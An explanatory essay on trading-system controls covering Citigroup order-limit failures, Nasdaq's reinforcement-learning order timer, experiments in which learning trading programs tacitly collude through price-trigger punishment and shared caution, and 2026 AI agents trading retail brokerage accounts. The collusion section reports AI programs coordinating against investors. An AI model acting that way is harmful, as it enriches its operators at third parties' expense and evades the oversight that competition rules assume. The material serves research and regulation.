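Traders object that tight limits block legitimate orders, including urgent hedges. This happened to Citigroup in May 2018, when a client wanted to move its shares there from another bank. The transfer required Citigroup to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares of one company at the day's closing price, so the two orders should have cancelled out. The exchange rejected both because each exceeded its €20 million limit for a single order. Staff noticed only the rejected purchase, split it in two and got an order for 2 million shares, with no price limit, into the closing auction. Without the matching sale, the purchase pushed the price up. The price fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million.

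The limit blocked a harmless trade, and the loss came from sending back only part of it. Citigroup later added a check that compares orders with each exchange's limits before they leave the firm. In its review, the bank also recommended software that recognises offsetting orders, so that it could match them internally.

In November 2020, a software update at Citigroup mistakenly applied clients' price limits to the firm's own hedges. A hedge for a $12.5 million basket filled slowly until a trader noticed and removed the limit. The loss was minor but could have been serious in a fast-moving market. The trader had closed a pop-up warning, and said that such warnings appeared frequently because of problems with market data and price limits. Too many soft alerts therefore cause harm, because people learn to ignore them.

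The objection that order caps block legitimate trades is weak when the cap is meant to catch gross errors. The client trade behind the 2022 mistake gave Citigroup an expected position of $1.075 billion, which it could have hedged in one basket under a $4 billion cap but not under a $1 billion cap. The mistaken basket was $444 billion, far above any plausible order, so the firm had plenty of room to set a cap that would stop the error and still allow legitimate trades.

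Price limits are harder to set because the right level changes with volatility. Raising Citigroup's threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020 was defensible, but the bank should not have left it there without review. An increase that expired after a month unless the risk team renewed it would have let the bank keep trading during the pandemic and restored the tighter limit long before May 2022.

A cap on total exposure needs an exception for orders that reduce risk. Otherwise Knight could not have sold the unwanted shares after reaching a cap. The software needs records of the whole position to apply this exception correctly, because a sale of European shares looks like a new bet if the client's futures trade is missing.

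When a hard block stops any other order, the firm needs a quick way to get approval from someone outside the trading desk. ESMA expects firms to have a written procedure for orders they still want to send after a breach. For hedges, the procedure must work within minutes and on public holidays, so the approver needs a trained deputy. Citigroup had a stand-in on 2 May 2022, but that person did not normally monitor the orders in question.

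## Nasdaq's machine-learned order timer

The US stock exchange Nasdaq uses a trained neural network to set how long certain orders must wait before they can trade. In normal markets, the wait is between 0.25 and 2.50 milliseconds (thousandths of a second). Because the network controls only this number, it can go wrong in far fewer ways than the programs at Knight and Citigroup, where controls had to catch almost any mistake. Investors and their brokers decide what to buy or sell, and they are free to use other order types.

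The SEC approved Nasdaq's Dynamic Midpoint Extended Life Order (Dynamic M-ELO) in September 2023, and Nasdaq finished rolling it out in the second quarter of 2024. *Nasdaq Finalizes Rollout of AI Order Type* (Basar, 2024) calls it the first AI-powered order type to win SEC approval.

### Midpoint orders and stale prices

Suppose the best bid for a share is $20.00 and the best offer is $20.04. A buyer in a hurry pays $20.04, and a seller in a hurry gets $20.00. If both use midpoint orders, they trade at $20.02 and each gets a price two cents better, but they may have to wait for each other. Nasdaq's rule text defines an M-ELO as a midpoint order that other traders can't see and that can't trade until a holding period has passed. Hidden orders suit a pension fund that doesn't want other traders to know it is selling a large block.

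The midpoint depends on quotes that may be about to change. Suppose good news is about to move the quotes to $20.06 and $20.10. A fast trader who notices first, perhaps because quotes on one exchange have already moved, buys from the waiting pension fund at $20.02 and sells a moment later at $20.06. The trader makes four cents a share because the fund's order still traded at the old midpoint. With a holding period, the trader's order has to wait too. By the time it can trade, the midpoint is $20.08, so the trader can no longer make that profit.

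Waiting can also prevent trades. Execution algorithms often move unfilled orders between trading venues, so two orders that could have matched may not be on the same venue at the same time. Nasdaq set the holding period at half a second in 2018 and cut it to 10 milliseconds in 2020. It had studied past trades and found that the shorter wait would change the price move after a trade by only 0.10 basis points on average (a basis point is a hundredth of a percent). Some users still found 10 milliseconds too long, so Nasdaq looked for a way to shorten the wait in calm markets without losing protection in volatile ones.

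### How the network sets the timer

According to the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 2 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2023), every stock starts the day at 9:30 a.m. with a timer of 1.25 milliseconds. Every 30 seconds, the network can leave a stock's timer unchanged or move it up or down by 0.25 or 0.50 milliseconds. The timer has only ten possible values in normal markets and takes at least 90 seconds to rise from its starting value to the maximum.

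The network bases each choice on 142 inputs. Some describe the whole market for the stock, such as the variation in quotes and the gap between bid and offer. Others describe M-ELO orders alone, such as the number of participants placing sell orders. An increase in any of these three tends to lengthen the timer, while larger trades tend to shorten it. The current timer is also an input. According to Nasdaq's list, a higher value tends to "accelerate" the timer, which appears to mean that the network usually shortens a long wait.

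Nasdaq trained the network by reinforcement learning, with a reward based on two measures. The fill rate is the number of shares traded divided by the number of shares in incoming orders. The markout is how far the midpoint moves in a set time after a trade, in either direction. If the midpoint goes from $20.02 to $20.03 within a second, the markout is about 5 basis points. In simplified form,

reward = λ × (M₁₀ − M) + (1 − λ) × (F − F₁₀)

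M is the average markout with the network's timer, weighted by shares traded, and F is the fill rate. M₁₀ and F₁₀ are the same measures in a simulation with the old 10-millisecond timer, and λ sets the balance between lowering the markout and raising the fill rate. Suppose a shorter timer raises the fill rate from 0.30 to 0.33 and the markout from 1.0 to 1.1 basis points. With λ at 0.5, the reward is −0.035, so training discourages the change. With λ at 0.2, it is 0.004, so training slightly favours the change.

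*Applying Artificial Intelligence & Reinforcement Learning Methods Towards Improving Execution Outcomes* (Kafkes, Puig Ruiz and colleagues, 2022), the research paper behind the system, prints the markout difference with its terms reversed. That would reward larger price moves, so it is probably a misprint. The network has more than 35,000 parameters and estimates the long-term reward of each of the five permitted changes. It was trained on simulated trading in 380 stocks during the first quarter of 2022, a total of more than 18 million half-minute periods.

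### One update and a sudden price swing

Suppose a stock's timer is at 1.00 millisecond just before 11:10:00. The network can set it to 0.50, 0.75, 1.00, 1.25 or 1.50 milliseconds. Over the past 30 seconds, the quotes have become more variable and the gap between bid and offer has widened. The network therefore estimates that the largest increase will bring the highest long-term reward, and sets the timer to 1.50.

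The new value also applies to orders that are already waiting, counted from when they arrived. If the timer rises from 1 to 1.5 milliseconds, an order that arrived 0.9 milliseconds before the update has to wait another 0.6 milliseconds instead of another 0.1. When the timer is cut, the same rule prevents a newer order from becoming eligible to trade before an older one.

Four seconds later, the price jumps. The next scheduled update is still 26 seconds away, so a separate fixed rule takes over. Whenever the quotes change, the system compares the highest and lowest midpoints of the past three seconds. In an example from the SEC's order, these are $10.05 and $10.00, and the threshold for the stock is three cents. The five-cent range exceeds the threshold, so the timer rises to 12 milliseconds for three quarters of a second. If another quote change in that time also shows a range above three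 cents, that period restarts. Once prices have settled, the timer returns to 1.50 milliseconds.

The system recalculates each stock's threshold daily, choosing the value that would have kept the rule active for as close as possible to 1% of the previous trading day, or about four minutes. The timer also goes to 12 milliseconds, the longest wait, after a trading halt and whenever an update produces no signal from the network. The longest wait is a sensible default for a missing signal. At Citigroup, by contrast, a missing price feed weakened two of the checks on an order.

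### Retraining and new approval

Nasdaq retrains the network every week while the market is closed. Retraining changes the weight of each input but not the list of inputs or the two goals. Nasdaq uses the new version only if it scores better than the current one. Between retrainings, the same inputs always produce the same choice.

| Change | New SEC approval? |
|---|---|
| Weights of the 142 inputs | No |
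| Adding or removing an input | Yes |
| Range of the timer or size of its steps | Yes |
| How often the timer can change | Yes |
| Rules for the 12-millisecond fallback | Yes |

Nasdaq promised to keep every version for the SEC to inspect, and to alert traders before using one that it expects to change fill rates or markouts by 10% or more. That test compares each version only with the one before it, so five weekly changes of 9% in the same direction would compound to 54% without triggering an alert. ESMA's warning that many small recalibrations can amount to a material change applies here. A yearly comparison with the version the SEC first approved would help reveal such gradual changes.

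### Simulated gains and results since launch

Before launch, Nasdaq reported that the learned timer raised fill rates by 20.3% and reduced markouts by 11.4% compared with the 10-millisecond timer. The first figure seems to be a relative change, which would raise a fill rate of 30% to about 36%. Nasdaq also advertised a combined improvement of 31.7%, which is the sum of the two percentages and has no clear meaning.

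The exchange that sells the product produced these figures with a simulator. Kafkes and colleagues replayed past orders through a program that matched buyers with sellers. They had to guess when traders would have cancelled under a different timer, so they drew random cancellations based on each trader's past behaviour. To check the simulator, they ran it with a 10-millisecond timer and found that its trades closely matched the real ones, though there were slightly too few. But the learned timer never exceeds 2.50 milliseconds in normal markets, and this check gives little evidence of the simulator's accuracy in that range. Fast traders might also behave differently once the wait is shorter. The results for the learned hedges also depended on a simulator.

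Nasdaq also tested a timer set at random, which raised simulated fill rates by roughly 22%. Most of the gain in fill rates therefore probably came from shorter waits in general rather than the network's choices. Any case for using the network has to be based on markouts, or on how well it balances them against fill rates.

According to Basar, Nasdaq's chief executive, Adena Friedman, said in July 2024 that volumes and fill rates had each improved by 20%. Nasdaq's monthly figures look worse. The table compares March 2024, the last full month of the old timer, with May, when Nasdaq completed the change.

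| Shares in the order | Fill rate in March | Fill rate in May |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 86.0% | 80.0% |
| 101–250 | 70.6% | 65.3% |
| 251–500 | 62.6% | 59.5% |
| 501–1,000 | 51.2% | 47.1% |
| 1,001–2,000 | 41.3% | 36.5% |
| 2,001–5,000 | 26.3% | 24.5% |
| More than 5,000 | 10.9% | 10.3% |

Markouts for orders already waiting when a trade occurred worsened by 0.1 to 0.2 basis points in six of eight size groups. They improved in the smallest group and stayed the same in the remaining one.

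Friedman may have compared different months. The overall fill rate can also rise while the rate in every size group falls, if more of the orders are small. For example, if the smallest orders went from 50% to 70% of all shares ordered and the largest orders made up the rest, the overall rate would rise from about 48% to 59%, but this would not show that the timer had helped anyone.

Two months are too few to show that the network made things worse, even though the VIX was similar in both. But the simulated gains did not appear straight away. Nasdaq could have measured the network's effect during the rollout by keeping the old timer for a random half of stocks and publishing the difference.

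The order type still seems to be in use. PolicyRisk's *Nasdaq Goes Nearly 24/7*, a summary of Nasdaq's plan for overnight trading, lists M-ELOs among the daytime order types that will not be available at night. There is no sign of a later change to the 0.25–2.50 range. During the rollout, however, Nasdaq told traders that some stocks might go back to the old 10-millisecond timer in the second half of May 2024 if the company had just gone public or had a corporate action, such as a share split. The approved rule did not include that value. A longer wait was unlikely to hurt anyone much, but limits on a network don't prevent its operators from choosing a value outside them.

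### Objections before the approval

Critics complained first about opacity. Nasdaq's original filing, in December 2022, did not list all the inputs. After the first comments, Nasdaq added the list and its plans for retraining and for seeking approval of changes, according to the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Instituting Proceedings* (2023). One commenter found the list "vague, confusing, and perfunctory", and Nasdaq rewrote it. Critics also pointed to IEX, a rival exchange that publishes detailed notes on the formula it uses to protect orders from stale prices.

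The SEC conceded that the network's full details are "not readily intelligible" and that nobody could predict its timers precisely. It still approved the order type because traders knew the goals, the inputs and above all the limits. It didn't accept IEX as a standard, saying that each proposal must be judged on its own facts. The approval seems reasonable for a timer with ten possible values, because a trader can plan for a wait of up to 2.50 milliseconds, or 12 milliseconds in a volatile market, without knowing why the network chose a particular value. The case for approval would be much weaker if the network could choose prices.

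A second objection was that Nasdaq would be exercising discretion. Under US law, an exchange is expected to match orders by established methods, whereas a broker may use judgement. The commenter argued that the same order in the same market could get a different timer in August than in May because the model had been retrained. The SEC replied that Nasdaq fixes the procedure before each trading day and that the program can't depart from it. That is true within a day, but it doesn't fully answer the objection that retraining could change the timer between May and August.

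To assess fairness, Nasdaq compared simulated results for the firms behind more than 95% of M-ELO activity and reported that all of them gained. When the commenter asked about the remaining firms, Nasdaq found that their results varied more, but each had the same or a better fill rate. Nasdaq sent its last reply to the comments on 6 September 2023, and the SEC approved the proposal the next day, so critics had no time to examine the reply. The markout also ignores direction, so it can't show whether one kind of trader regularly gains at the expense of another.

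Nasdaq argued that manipulation would be hard because the timer depends on market-wide conditions, not on the activity of M-ELO users. But Nasdaq's own list of inputs includes the number of M-ELO sellers and the number of waiting bids, which partly contradicts this. The SEC made a better, narrower argument that moving the timer on purpose would be difficult with 142 inputs, many of them market-wide, and that there would be little to gain. In July 2023, M-ELO trades averaged about $625 million a day, or 0.12% of the US stock market.

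### How much a narrow range protects

The same figure gives a rough worst case. If a faulty network set every timer badly, costing one side of each trade a full basis point, the loss would be about $62,500 a day. The 2020 cut from 500 to 10 milliseconds had a tenth of that effect in Nasdaq's study. The limits also make testing easier, since engineers can simulate every permitted timer for each stock. But the limits only keep the harm small, and if the timer did lower fill rates in May 2024, it did so while staying within them.

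Brokers' execution algorithms usually control more than Nasdaq's timer does. The Canadian bank RBC offers one called Aiden, also trained by reinforcement learning. It sets how many shares to buy at each step and earns a higher reward for lower purchase prices, according to RBC Borealis' *Aiden reinforcement learning for order execution*. The client's order limits how many shares Aiden can buy but not how fast, so the broker also needs limits on rate and price, which the seller's program lacked in the 2010 flash crash. JPMorgan has an execution program called LOXM, but too little is publicly documented about its permitted actions for a useful comparison.

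Limits can also restrict the direction in which a program trades. Hudson River Trading (2026), a trading firm, describes a research project in which a program trained by reinforcement learning may trade only towards a target position set by a longer-term forecast. If the target is 10,000 shares and the program holds 4,000, it can buy but not sell. The researchers added this restriction to simplify the problem. It would also stop a faulty program from trading back and forth within its position limit, but it would not help if the target were wrong.

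A broker could borrow the timer's design by letting the network adjust a conventional schedule instead of choosing each order freely. If the schedule called for 1,000 shares in the next minute, the network might choose between 800 and 1,200, and the program would return to the plain schedule whenever the network's signal was missing. The broker would give up some possible savings on days when trading much faster or slower would be cheaper. But it could calculate the largest possible departure from the schedule before sending the first order, even if nobody could explain the network's choices. That calculation covers one program at a time, so it does not account for how several learning programs might respond to one another.

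## Experiments in which trading algorithms learn to collude

The volatility funds of 2018 harmed a market together because a formula made them all buy at once. Programs that learn from experience could also cause harm together, even if nobody codes them to act jointly. Each program's profits depend on what the others do, so their choices affect what it learns. Goldstein (2026) argues in *AI Trading in Financial Markets* that analysing one algorithm at a time is therefore insufficient. The best-known experiments test whether such programs can learn to collude without exchanging messages, which means earning more at other investors' expense than they would by competing.

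### Why trading less can pay more

Suppose investors expect a security to pay $100 at the end of the day, but two trading firms have worked out that it will pay $112. The price rises by $1 for every 100 shares the firms buy. Each firm chooses its order without seeing the other's.

| Firm A buys | Firm B buys | Price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 400 | $108 | $1,600 | $1,600 |
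| 300 | 300 | $106 | $1,800 | $1,800 |
| 400 | 300 | $107 | $2,000 | $1,500 |

If both firms buy 400 shares, neither can gain by changing only its own order. Economists call this a Nash equilibrium, and here it is the competitive outcome. If both buy 300, as a cartel would, each earns $200 more. But either firm could then earn another $200 by going back to 400, so both will keep buying 300 only if something discourages them from switching.

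When the two firms hold back, the investors who sell to them lose $3,600 in total instead of $3,200. The price also stops at $106, further from the security's true value of $112.

### The simulated market

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, tested whether learning programs would find the cartel outcome by themselves. Their market extends Albert Kyle's 1985 model. In each round, traders buy and sell a new asset that expires when the round ends. Two or more speculators know the asset's true value, while noise traders send random orders. A third group ignores news and buys more when the price is below its long-run average. A market maker sees only the combined orders of the speculators and noise traders, and sets a price that keeps its inventory and pricing errors small.

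The speculators are Q-learning programs, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each program keeps a table with an estimated long-term value, Q, for every order size in every situation. The situation, s, consists of the last price, the last asset's true value and the current asset's true value. With 15 order sizes, the table has 46,500 entries. After each round, the program updates the entry for the order x it has just placed:

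new Q(s, x) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, x) + α × (profit + ρ × best Q in the next situation)

The learning rate α is 0.01, and ρ, which measures patience, is 0.95. Suppose the old estimate is $30,000, the order earns $1,600 and the best entry for the next situation is $31,000. The term in brackets is $31,050, so the estimate rises to $30,010.50. At first the programs choose most orders at random. Over time they do this less often and instead choose the order with the highest estimate.

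Dou and colleagues measured collusion by how far profits rose from the competitive level towards the cartel level:

Δ = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (cartel profit − competitive profit)

In the example, a profit of $1,750 gives a Δ of 0.75. The main experiments used two speculators, and other experiments used up to nine. The researchers ran 1,000 simulations for each setting, and each simulation continued until no program had changed its strategy for a million rounds.

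### Punishing a rival who trades more

When noise traders' orders were tiny compared with the speculators', Δ averaged about 0.75. Profits were only about 10% higher than under competition, because even a perfect cartel of two speculators earns just 12.5% more in this kind of market.

To find out what sustained the restraint, Dou and colleagues made one trained program place a larger order for a single round, which raised its profit and lowered its rival's. In the next round, both programs traded aggressively and earned less than usual. Economists call this a price-trigger strategy. Traders hold back while prices stay calm, but a sharp price move sets off a short period of aggressive trading that makes deviating unprofitable.

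The programs reacted in the same way to a price move that no speculator had caused. The researchers added random orders equal to 0.25%, 2.5%, 11.5% or 15% of a speculator's average order. The smallest had no effect on later trading, but the other three triggered similarly aggressive trading in the next round. When the researchers removed the last price from the programs' inputs, Δ fell to zero. This is strong evidence that the restraint depended on monitoring prices.

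The programs did not need to reason about each other to reach this result. Early in training, large orders looked most profitable because rivals were trading at random. Once both programs placed large orders, profits fell, and the programs lowered their estimates of what those orders would earn. They occasionally tried other orders, and these trials showed that small orders earned more after a calm price. When both programs placed small orders, the price stayed calm.

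### Shared caution from biased learning

When noise is heavy, a program can infer little from the last price about what its rival did, so the punishment strategy can't work. The programs still earned more than the competitive profit because they shared a learning bias.

In the earlier example, suppose both firms buy 400 shares and noise traders happen to buy 500. The price rises to $113 and each firm loses $400. If noise traders sell 500 instead, the price is $103 and each firm earns $3,600. After several such losses, a program underestimates the profit from the large order and stops placing it, so the estimate stays too low. But after several lucky gains, it keeps placing the order until average results correct the estimate. Noise trading affects the profits from large orders more, so the programs tend to abandon them too soon. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity", in contrast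 to the "artificial intelligence" of the price-trigger strategy.

| | Little noise | Heavy noise |
|---|---|---|
| After one program trades more | Both trade aggressively | The rival doesn't react |
| Effect of still more noise | Less collusion | More collusion |
| Effect of more patience (higher ρ) | More collusion | Almost none |
| Effect of more speculators | Less collusion, from four upwards | Less collusion |
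| Average losses per round, in the model's units | 108 for investors who ignore news | 88 for those investors, 20 for noise traders |

When few investors ignored news, shared caution was also the only way the algorithms colluded, whatever the level of noise. The market maker then focuses on working out the asset's value from the orders it sees, so speculators have to trade cautiously and noise dominates prices.

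Both routes had similar effects on the market. The more the programs colluded, the less prices reflected the asset's true value. Liquidity also fell, in the sense that a random order left the market maker with a larger unwanted position.

The Δ score alone is weak evidence of collusion, because the researchers limited the programs to orders between slightly below the cartel size and slightly above the competitive size (290 to 410 shares in the example). Two programs that picked at random from 15 evenly spaced sizes in that range would score about 0.68. The case for the price-trigger strategy doesn't rest on the score alone, since the punishments are visible and Δ falls to zero without the price input. The case for shared caution is weaker, and its best support is that Δ kept rising as noise increased, which random choice would not explain. Repeating the experiment with a much wider range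 of orders would be useful.

### Runs on a simulated fund

The same kind of bias can also hurt the investors whose programs have it. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper, simulated a fund with 50 investors, 30 of whom could withdraw early. An investor who withdraws receives 1. To pay this, the fund has to sell assets worth 1.25, which leaves less for everyone else. If W investors withdraw, each one who stays receives

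(50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W) × 2θ

where θ measures the strength of the economy. Below a θ of 0.5, withdrawing is always better. Above about 0.77, staying is better even if the other 29 all leave. In between, the best choice depends on what others do.

The researchers trained 30 Q-learning investors for 500,000 rounds and repeated the training 25 times. The investors coordinated well, all withdrawing when θ was below about 0.56 and all staying when it was higher.

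The researchers then added default risk. The fund earned its full return with probability θ and nothing otherwise, which left the average payoff unchanged. But the Q-learning investors now withdrew at most values of θ, including those above 0.77, where withdrawing was plainly a mistake. All of them reliably stayed only when default was impossible.

Suppose θ is 0.8 and an investor's program correctly values staying at 1.6. The learning rate in this experiment was 0.1, so each default cuts the estimate by 10%. Five defaults in a row reduce it to 0.94, below the sure payment of 1. The chance of such a run is about 1 in 3,000, so it is almost certain to happen during long training. The program then withdraws and rarely tries staying again. A default also hits everyone who stayed, so many programs come to undervalue staying at the same time.

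The researchers also tested 30 copies of a language model, DeepSeek's R1, with identical instructions. Default risk hardly affected their decisions, because they compared average payoffs. The copies disagreed when θ was in the middle range, because only some expected the others to stay. Giving each copy a slightly different private estimate of θ made their expectations more alike.

In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, a summary published in May 2026, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues contrast the "win-win" of collusion with the "lose-lose" of a run and suggest circuit breakers as one remedy. A pause would slow the withdrawals, but it wouldn't correct the estimates behind them, so the programs would probably withdraw once it ended. The experiment also gives each program far more practice than an investor could get from real fund crises. It is best read as a warning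 about training in which programs experience rare losses and then stop experimenting.

### Market makers and order execution

Market makers can collude by keeping a wide gap between their buying and selling prices. In *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024), Cont and Xiong trained competing market makers with deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks instead of a table, and the gap settled above the competitive level. *Memory-Induced Supra-Competitive Outcomes Between Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents in Optimal Trade Execution* (2026) links unusually high profits among execution algorithms to the programs' memory, much as the price-trigger strategy depends on the last price. In related simulations in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, programs that could plan ahead also learned to manipulate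 prices together.

Trading programs can also make similar trades without colluding, for example if they were trained on similar data or run the same model. According to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), market rules can produce sensible prices even when individual traders are naive, but only if the traders' errors are independent.

FMSB describes a hypothetical case that combines these concerns. Two large dealers independently use reinforcement learning to trade the bonds of medium-sized companies. Each program adjusts its prices and order sizes with little human input. Both programs might stop quoting at the same moment, causing a sharp price swing. One program might also wrongly treat the effect of its own trades as a market signal and trade even faster.

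FMSB argues that the risk of collusion between trading algorithms is in principle no different from the risk between two human traders, or between two firms with highly automated strategies. This is partly right, since people can also learn to avoid competing. In the 1990s, for example, researchers noticed that Nasdaq dealers rarely quoted certain shares in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more.

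However, FMSB also expects coordinated behaviour to depend on objectives that encourage it. In the experiments by Dou and colleagues, each program's only objective was its own profit, which a trading firm would naturally choose. Shared caution differs from human collusion because it doesn't require either program to detect that it has a rival.

### From the simulation to real markets

Training took between 20 million and 50 billion rounds. At one round per second during US trading hours, that would take between about three years and more than 8,000 years. At one round per millisecond, the shortest training would take less than a day and the longest about eight and a half years. A real market would change a great deal in that time.

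Dou and colleagues reply that firms train their programs in simulators before using them. This solves the problem of how long the programs take to learn, but a firm doesn't have its rivals' programs to put in its simulator. A program that has learned to cooperate with copies of itself may not cooperate with a different one. The risk of collusion is greater if several firms buy the same program from one supplier.

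Two speculators are a poor model of the market for a large company's shares, which thousands of accounts trade. They better represent the market for a bond with a handful of dealers, so FMSB's scenario is among the more plausible settings for this behaviour.

Q-learning is also a simple method. More capable learners might discover that larger orders earn more and abandon the shared caution. A firm's engineers could do the same, since a program that trades too little gives up profit. I therefore expect shared caution to be less durable in practice than the price-trigger strategy, where trading more costs money later. Better learners might make the price-trigger strategy stronger. When Dou and colleagues gave their programs a longer memory, collusion and profits increased.

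There is no confirmed case of learning programs colluding in a financial market. Goldstein says that the data needed for such research are not readily available, so the lack of cases is only mild reassurance. The closest real-world evidence comes from German petrol stations, where profit margins rose gradually over a couple of years after many stations adopted pricing algorithms, according to *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026). Petrol stations can see each other's prices directly, so they can notice a rival's price cut more easily than traders can infer a rival's orders from a noisy market price.

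Dou and colleagues cite Nasdaq's order timer as a sign that exchanges and traders are adopting reinforcement learning. But the timer doesn't set prices or quantities, so it couldn't collude in this way. The experiments show that ordinary profit-seeking programs can learn to collude under favourable conditions, but not how often those conditions occur.

### What order limits can't detect

In the two-firm example, the collusive order is 300 shares and the competitive one is 400, so any size limit that permits competition also permits collusion. A limit of 300 shares would hold both firms to the collusive quantity. Price limits have the same weakness. If two dealers buy a bond at $99.50 and sell it at $100.50 when competition would produce $99.80 and $100.20, neither dealer's prices look like errors.

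A firm can check its own orders for misleading patterns, but it can't see its rivals' orders. Only someone with records from several firms, such as an exchange or a regulator, can see joint conduct. The CFTC had such records for the flash crash.

With such records, an analyst could study what happens after a sudden price move. The experiments suggest a distinctive pattern, with no reaction to small moves and nearly the same reaction to all moves above some threshold. Finding this pattern would not prove collusion, because dealers also change their behaviour together when a price jump signals real news. Moves caused by a large order clearly unrelated to news, such as an index fund's rebalancing, would make a cleaner test.

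Shared caution leaves no such pattern, so an analyst would have to compare trading with an estimate of the competitive level. For an expiring option, the final payoff is known the same day. In the example, competition moves the price two thirds of the way from $100 to $112, while collusion moves it only halfway. But the analyst would also need to know how many firms had the information in advance, because a single firm with that information would also move the price halfway.

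Testing programs before launch avoids some of these problems. A firm could run its program against copies of itself and against different programs, make one of them trade more for a round, and watch how the others respond. A regulator with access to several firms' programs could run them against each other, which no firm can do alone.

### Agreement and intent

US law on collusion requires an agreement. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, applies to collusion in financial markets alongside securities law. Dou and colleagues write that enforcers look for explicit communication or evidence of shared intent, and that AI collusion therefore falls outside existing antitrust enforcement. Two programs that each respond to a public price send each other no messages, and their developers may never have considered that the programs could collude.

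Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" and asks how there can be secret agreements without agreements. This is a fair point about language, especially for shared caution, which some economists wouldn't call collusion either, but it doesn't settle whether the conduct is harmful. Investors who sell to the two firms at $106 lose the same $3,600 whether the firms' managers made a deal or their programs learned from experience.

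UK firms remain legally responsible for what their agents do, but this helps only if the conduct breaks a rule. A rule against the outcome would be hard to write, because firms have no duty to buy 400 shares instead of 300, and a high profit may reflect better research. A duty to test for joint behaviour and act on the results seems more workable, because a regulator could enforce it without proving intent, as in the Betterment case.

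Restricting the programs is riskier. Limiting their memory might prevent price-trigger strategies, but Dou and colleagues warn that it could worsen the learning bias and so increase shared caution. Adding competitors reduced both kinds of collusion in their simulations and requires no judgement about intent. But regulators would need to count independent programs as well as firms, since ten dealers who rent the same program may behave much like one dealer.

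## AI agents with their own brokerage accounts in 2026

The learning programs in those experiments traded in simulated markets and could choose only the size of an order. In 2026 several US retail brokers let customers hand real accounts to AI agents, which take instructions in plain English and can choose what to trade and when. One of the largest of these brokers, Robinhood, a trading app with about 29 million customers, launched its version, Agentic Trading, on 27 May.

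### How an agent connects and trades

A Robinhood customer gives a language model from another company, such as Claude or ChatGPT, the address of a Robinhood server. The server uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets a model use external software. The customer then logs in, opens a separate agentic account and moves money into it. According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, the agent can read balances, positions, order history and account numbers in all of the customer's Robinhood accounts, but it can place trades only in the agentic account.

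The server gives the agent a fixed set of tools. An early list in Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* contains ten. Seven look up information such as prices and positions, one simulates an order and returns warnings, one places orders and one cancels them. If a customer types "Buy $200 of Ford stock", the model might look up the ticker, request a price, simulate the order and place it. Robinhood sends a notification to the customer's phone and adds the trade to an activity feed.

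The list has separate tools for simulating and placing an order. At launch, Robinhood (2026) promised that agents would preview trades "when appropriate", but customers could tell an agent to trade without asking, so whether a preview appeared depended largely on the instruction and how the model followed it. Robinhood has since begun adding an account setting, Trade Approvals, that requires the customer to confirm each trade.

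On 29 September Robinhood (2026) announced Robinhood Agents, which run inside the app and need no outside connection. The customer names the agent, funds the account and picks a model from OpenAI or another supplier. Trade Approvals are on by default, but the customer can switch them off. Customers who connect an outside agent may not have the setting yet, according to Finder, a comparison site that earns money from some of the companies it features. At first, agents could buy only shares. They can now buy options and cryptocurrency too, but they can't place options orders that combine several contracts or move cryptocurrency out of the account.

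A customer can disconnect an agent with one tap, but this may not stop orders the agent has already placed. Under Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, which sets the terms for employees who tested an early version of the in-app agent, pausing the agent stops new instructions but doesn't cancel orders that Robinhood has already received. If the public version works the same way, an order to buy a share at $40 could still go through hours after the customer switched the agent off.

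### Many small accounts

Robinhood customers had opened more than 70,000 agentic accounts by early July, according to The Information, a technology news site. By late September, more than 150,000 customers had one. Finder later put the number at about 200,000, with more than $1.6 billion traded. On the third-quarter earnings call, chief executive Vlad Tenev said the accounts held over $250 million, according to a Chinese transcript in 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026).

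If the last three figures describe roughly the same date, the average customer keeps $1,250 in the account and has traded $8,000, more than six times the account's present value, in about five months. The true rate may be lower because the volume is "notional", which can count an option at the value of the shares behind it. Even so, this looks more like active trading than rebalancing, which usually moves only a small part of a portfolio.

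Robinhood announced that agents were using its tools nearly 30 million times a day, or about 200 times a day for each customer. Few of these uses can have been trades, since most of the tools on the early list only look things up and only $8,000 had been traded per customer since May. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, describes the same figure as the number of times a day that agents were "transacting".

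Agentic accounts hold less than 0.1% of the nearly $400 billion on Robinhood's platform. The Information reports that customers mostly treat them as experiments. Some use the agent mainly for research, and others make several agents compete. Robinhood has announced the number of accounts and the money in them, but customers would learn more from the agents' returns after costs and the number of disputed trades.

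Robinhood's app does not yet offer unattended trading. The company has announced a feature called Loops, which turns a strategy into a standing instruction that the agent carries out around the clock, but its product page, *Put institutional power to work*, still listed Loops as "coming soon" at the end of October. Customers with outside agents may not have to wait, since Robinhood already suggests that they automate strategies such as buying $100 of a stock whenever it falls 2% in a day.

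### Limits in software and limits in the instruction

A customer can type "never put more than 10% in one company" into the chat, but the limit holds only if the model applies it correctly to every later order. If the broker's software checked the same limit, it would reject any order that took a holding above 10%, even if the model had approved it.

Other brokers set this limit differently. Public, an investing app, launched Agents on 31 March 2026. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, followed with Coinbase for Agents on 11 June, and the online bank SoFi introduced Composer later that month. Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* is the table's main source for these three services.

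| Service | What the customer sets | What software appears to enforce | What the model still decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robinhood with an outside agent | The money in the account and the instruction | The balance, the permitted kinds of order, and approvals where available | What to buy, when, and how much of the balance to use |
| Robinhood Agents | The same, plus trade approvals | The same, with approvals on by default | The same, once the customer turns approvals off |
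| Public's Agents | A strategy, which the customer approves before it starts | No start without approval | Depends on how exact the strategy is |
| Coinbase for Agents | Maximum trade size and total spending | Both maximums | What to buy within them |
| SoFi's Composer | Fixed rules, which the customer can test on past prices | The rules themselves | Little or nothing once trading starts |

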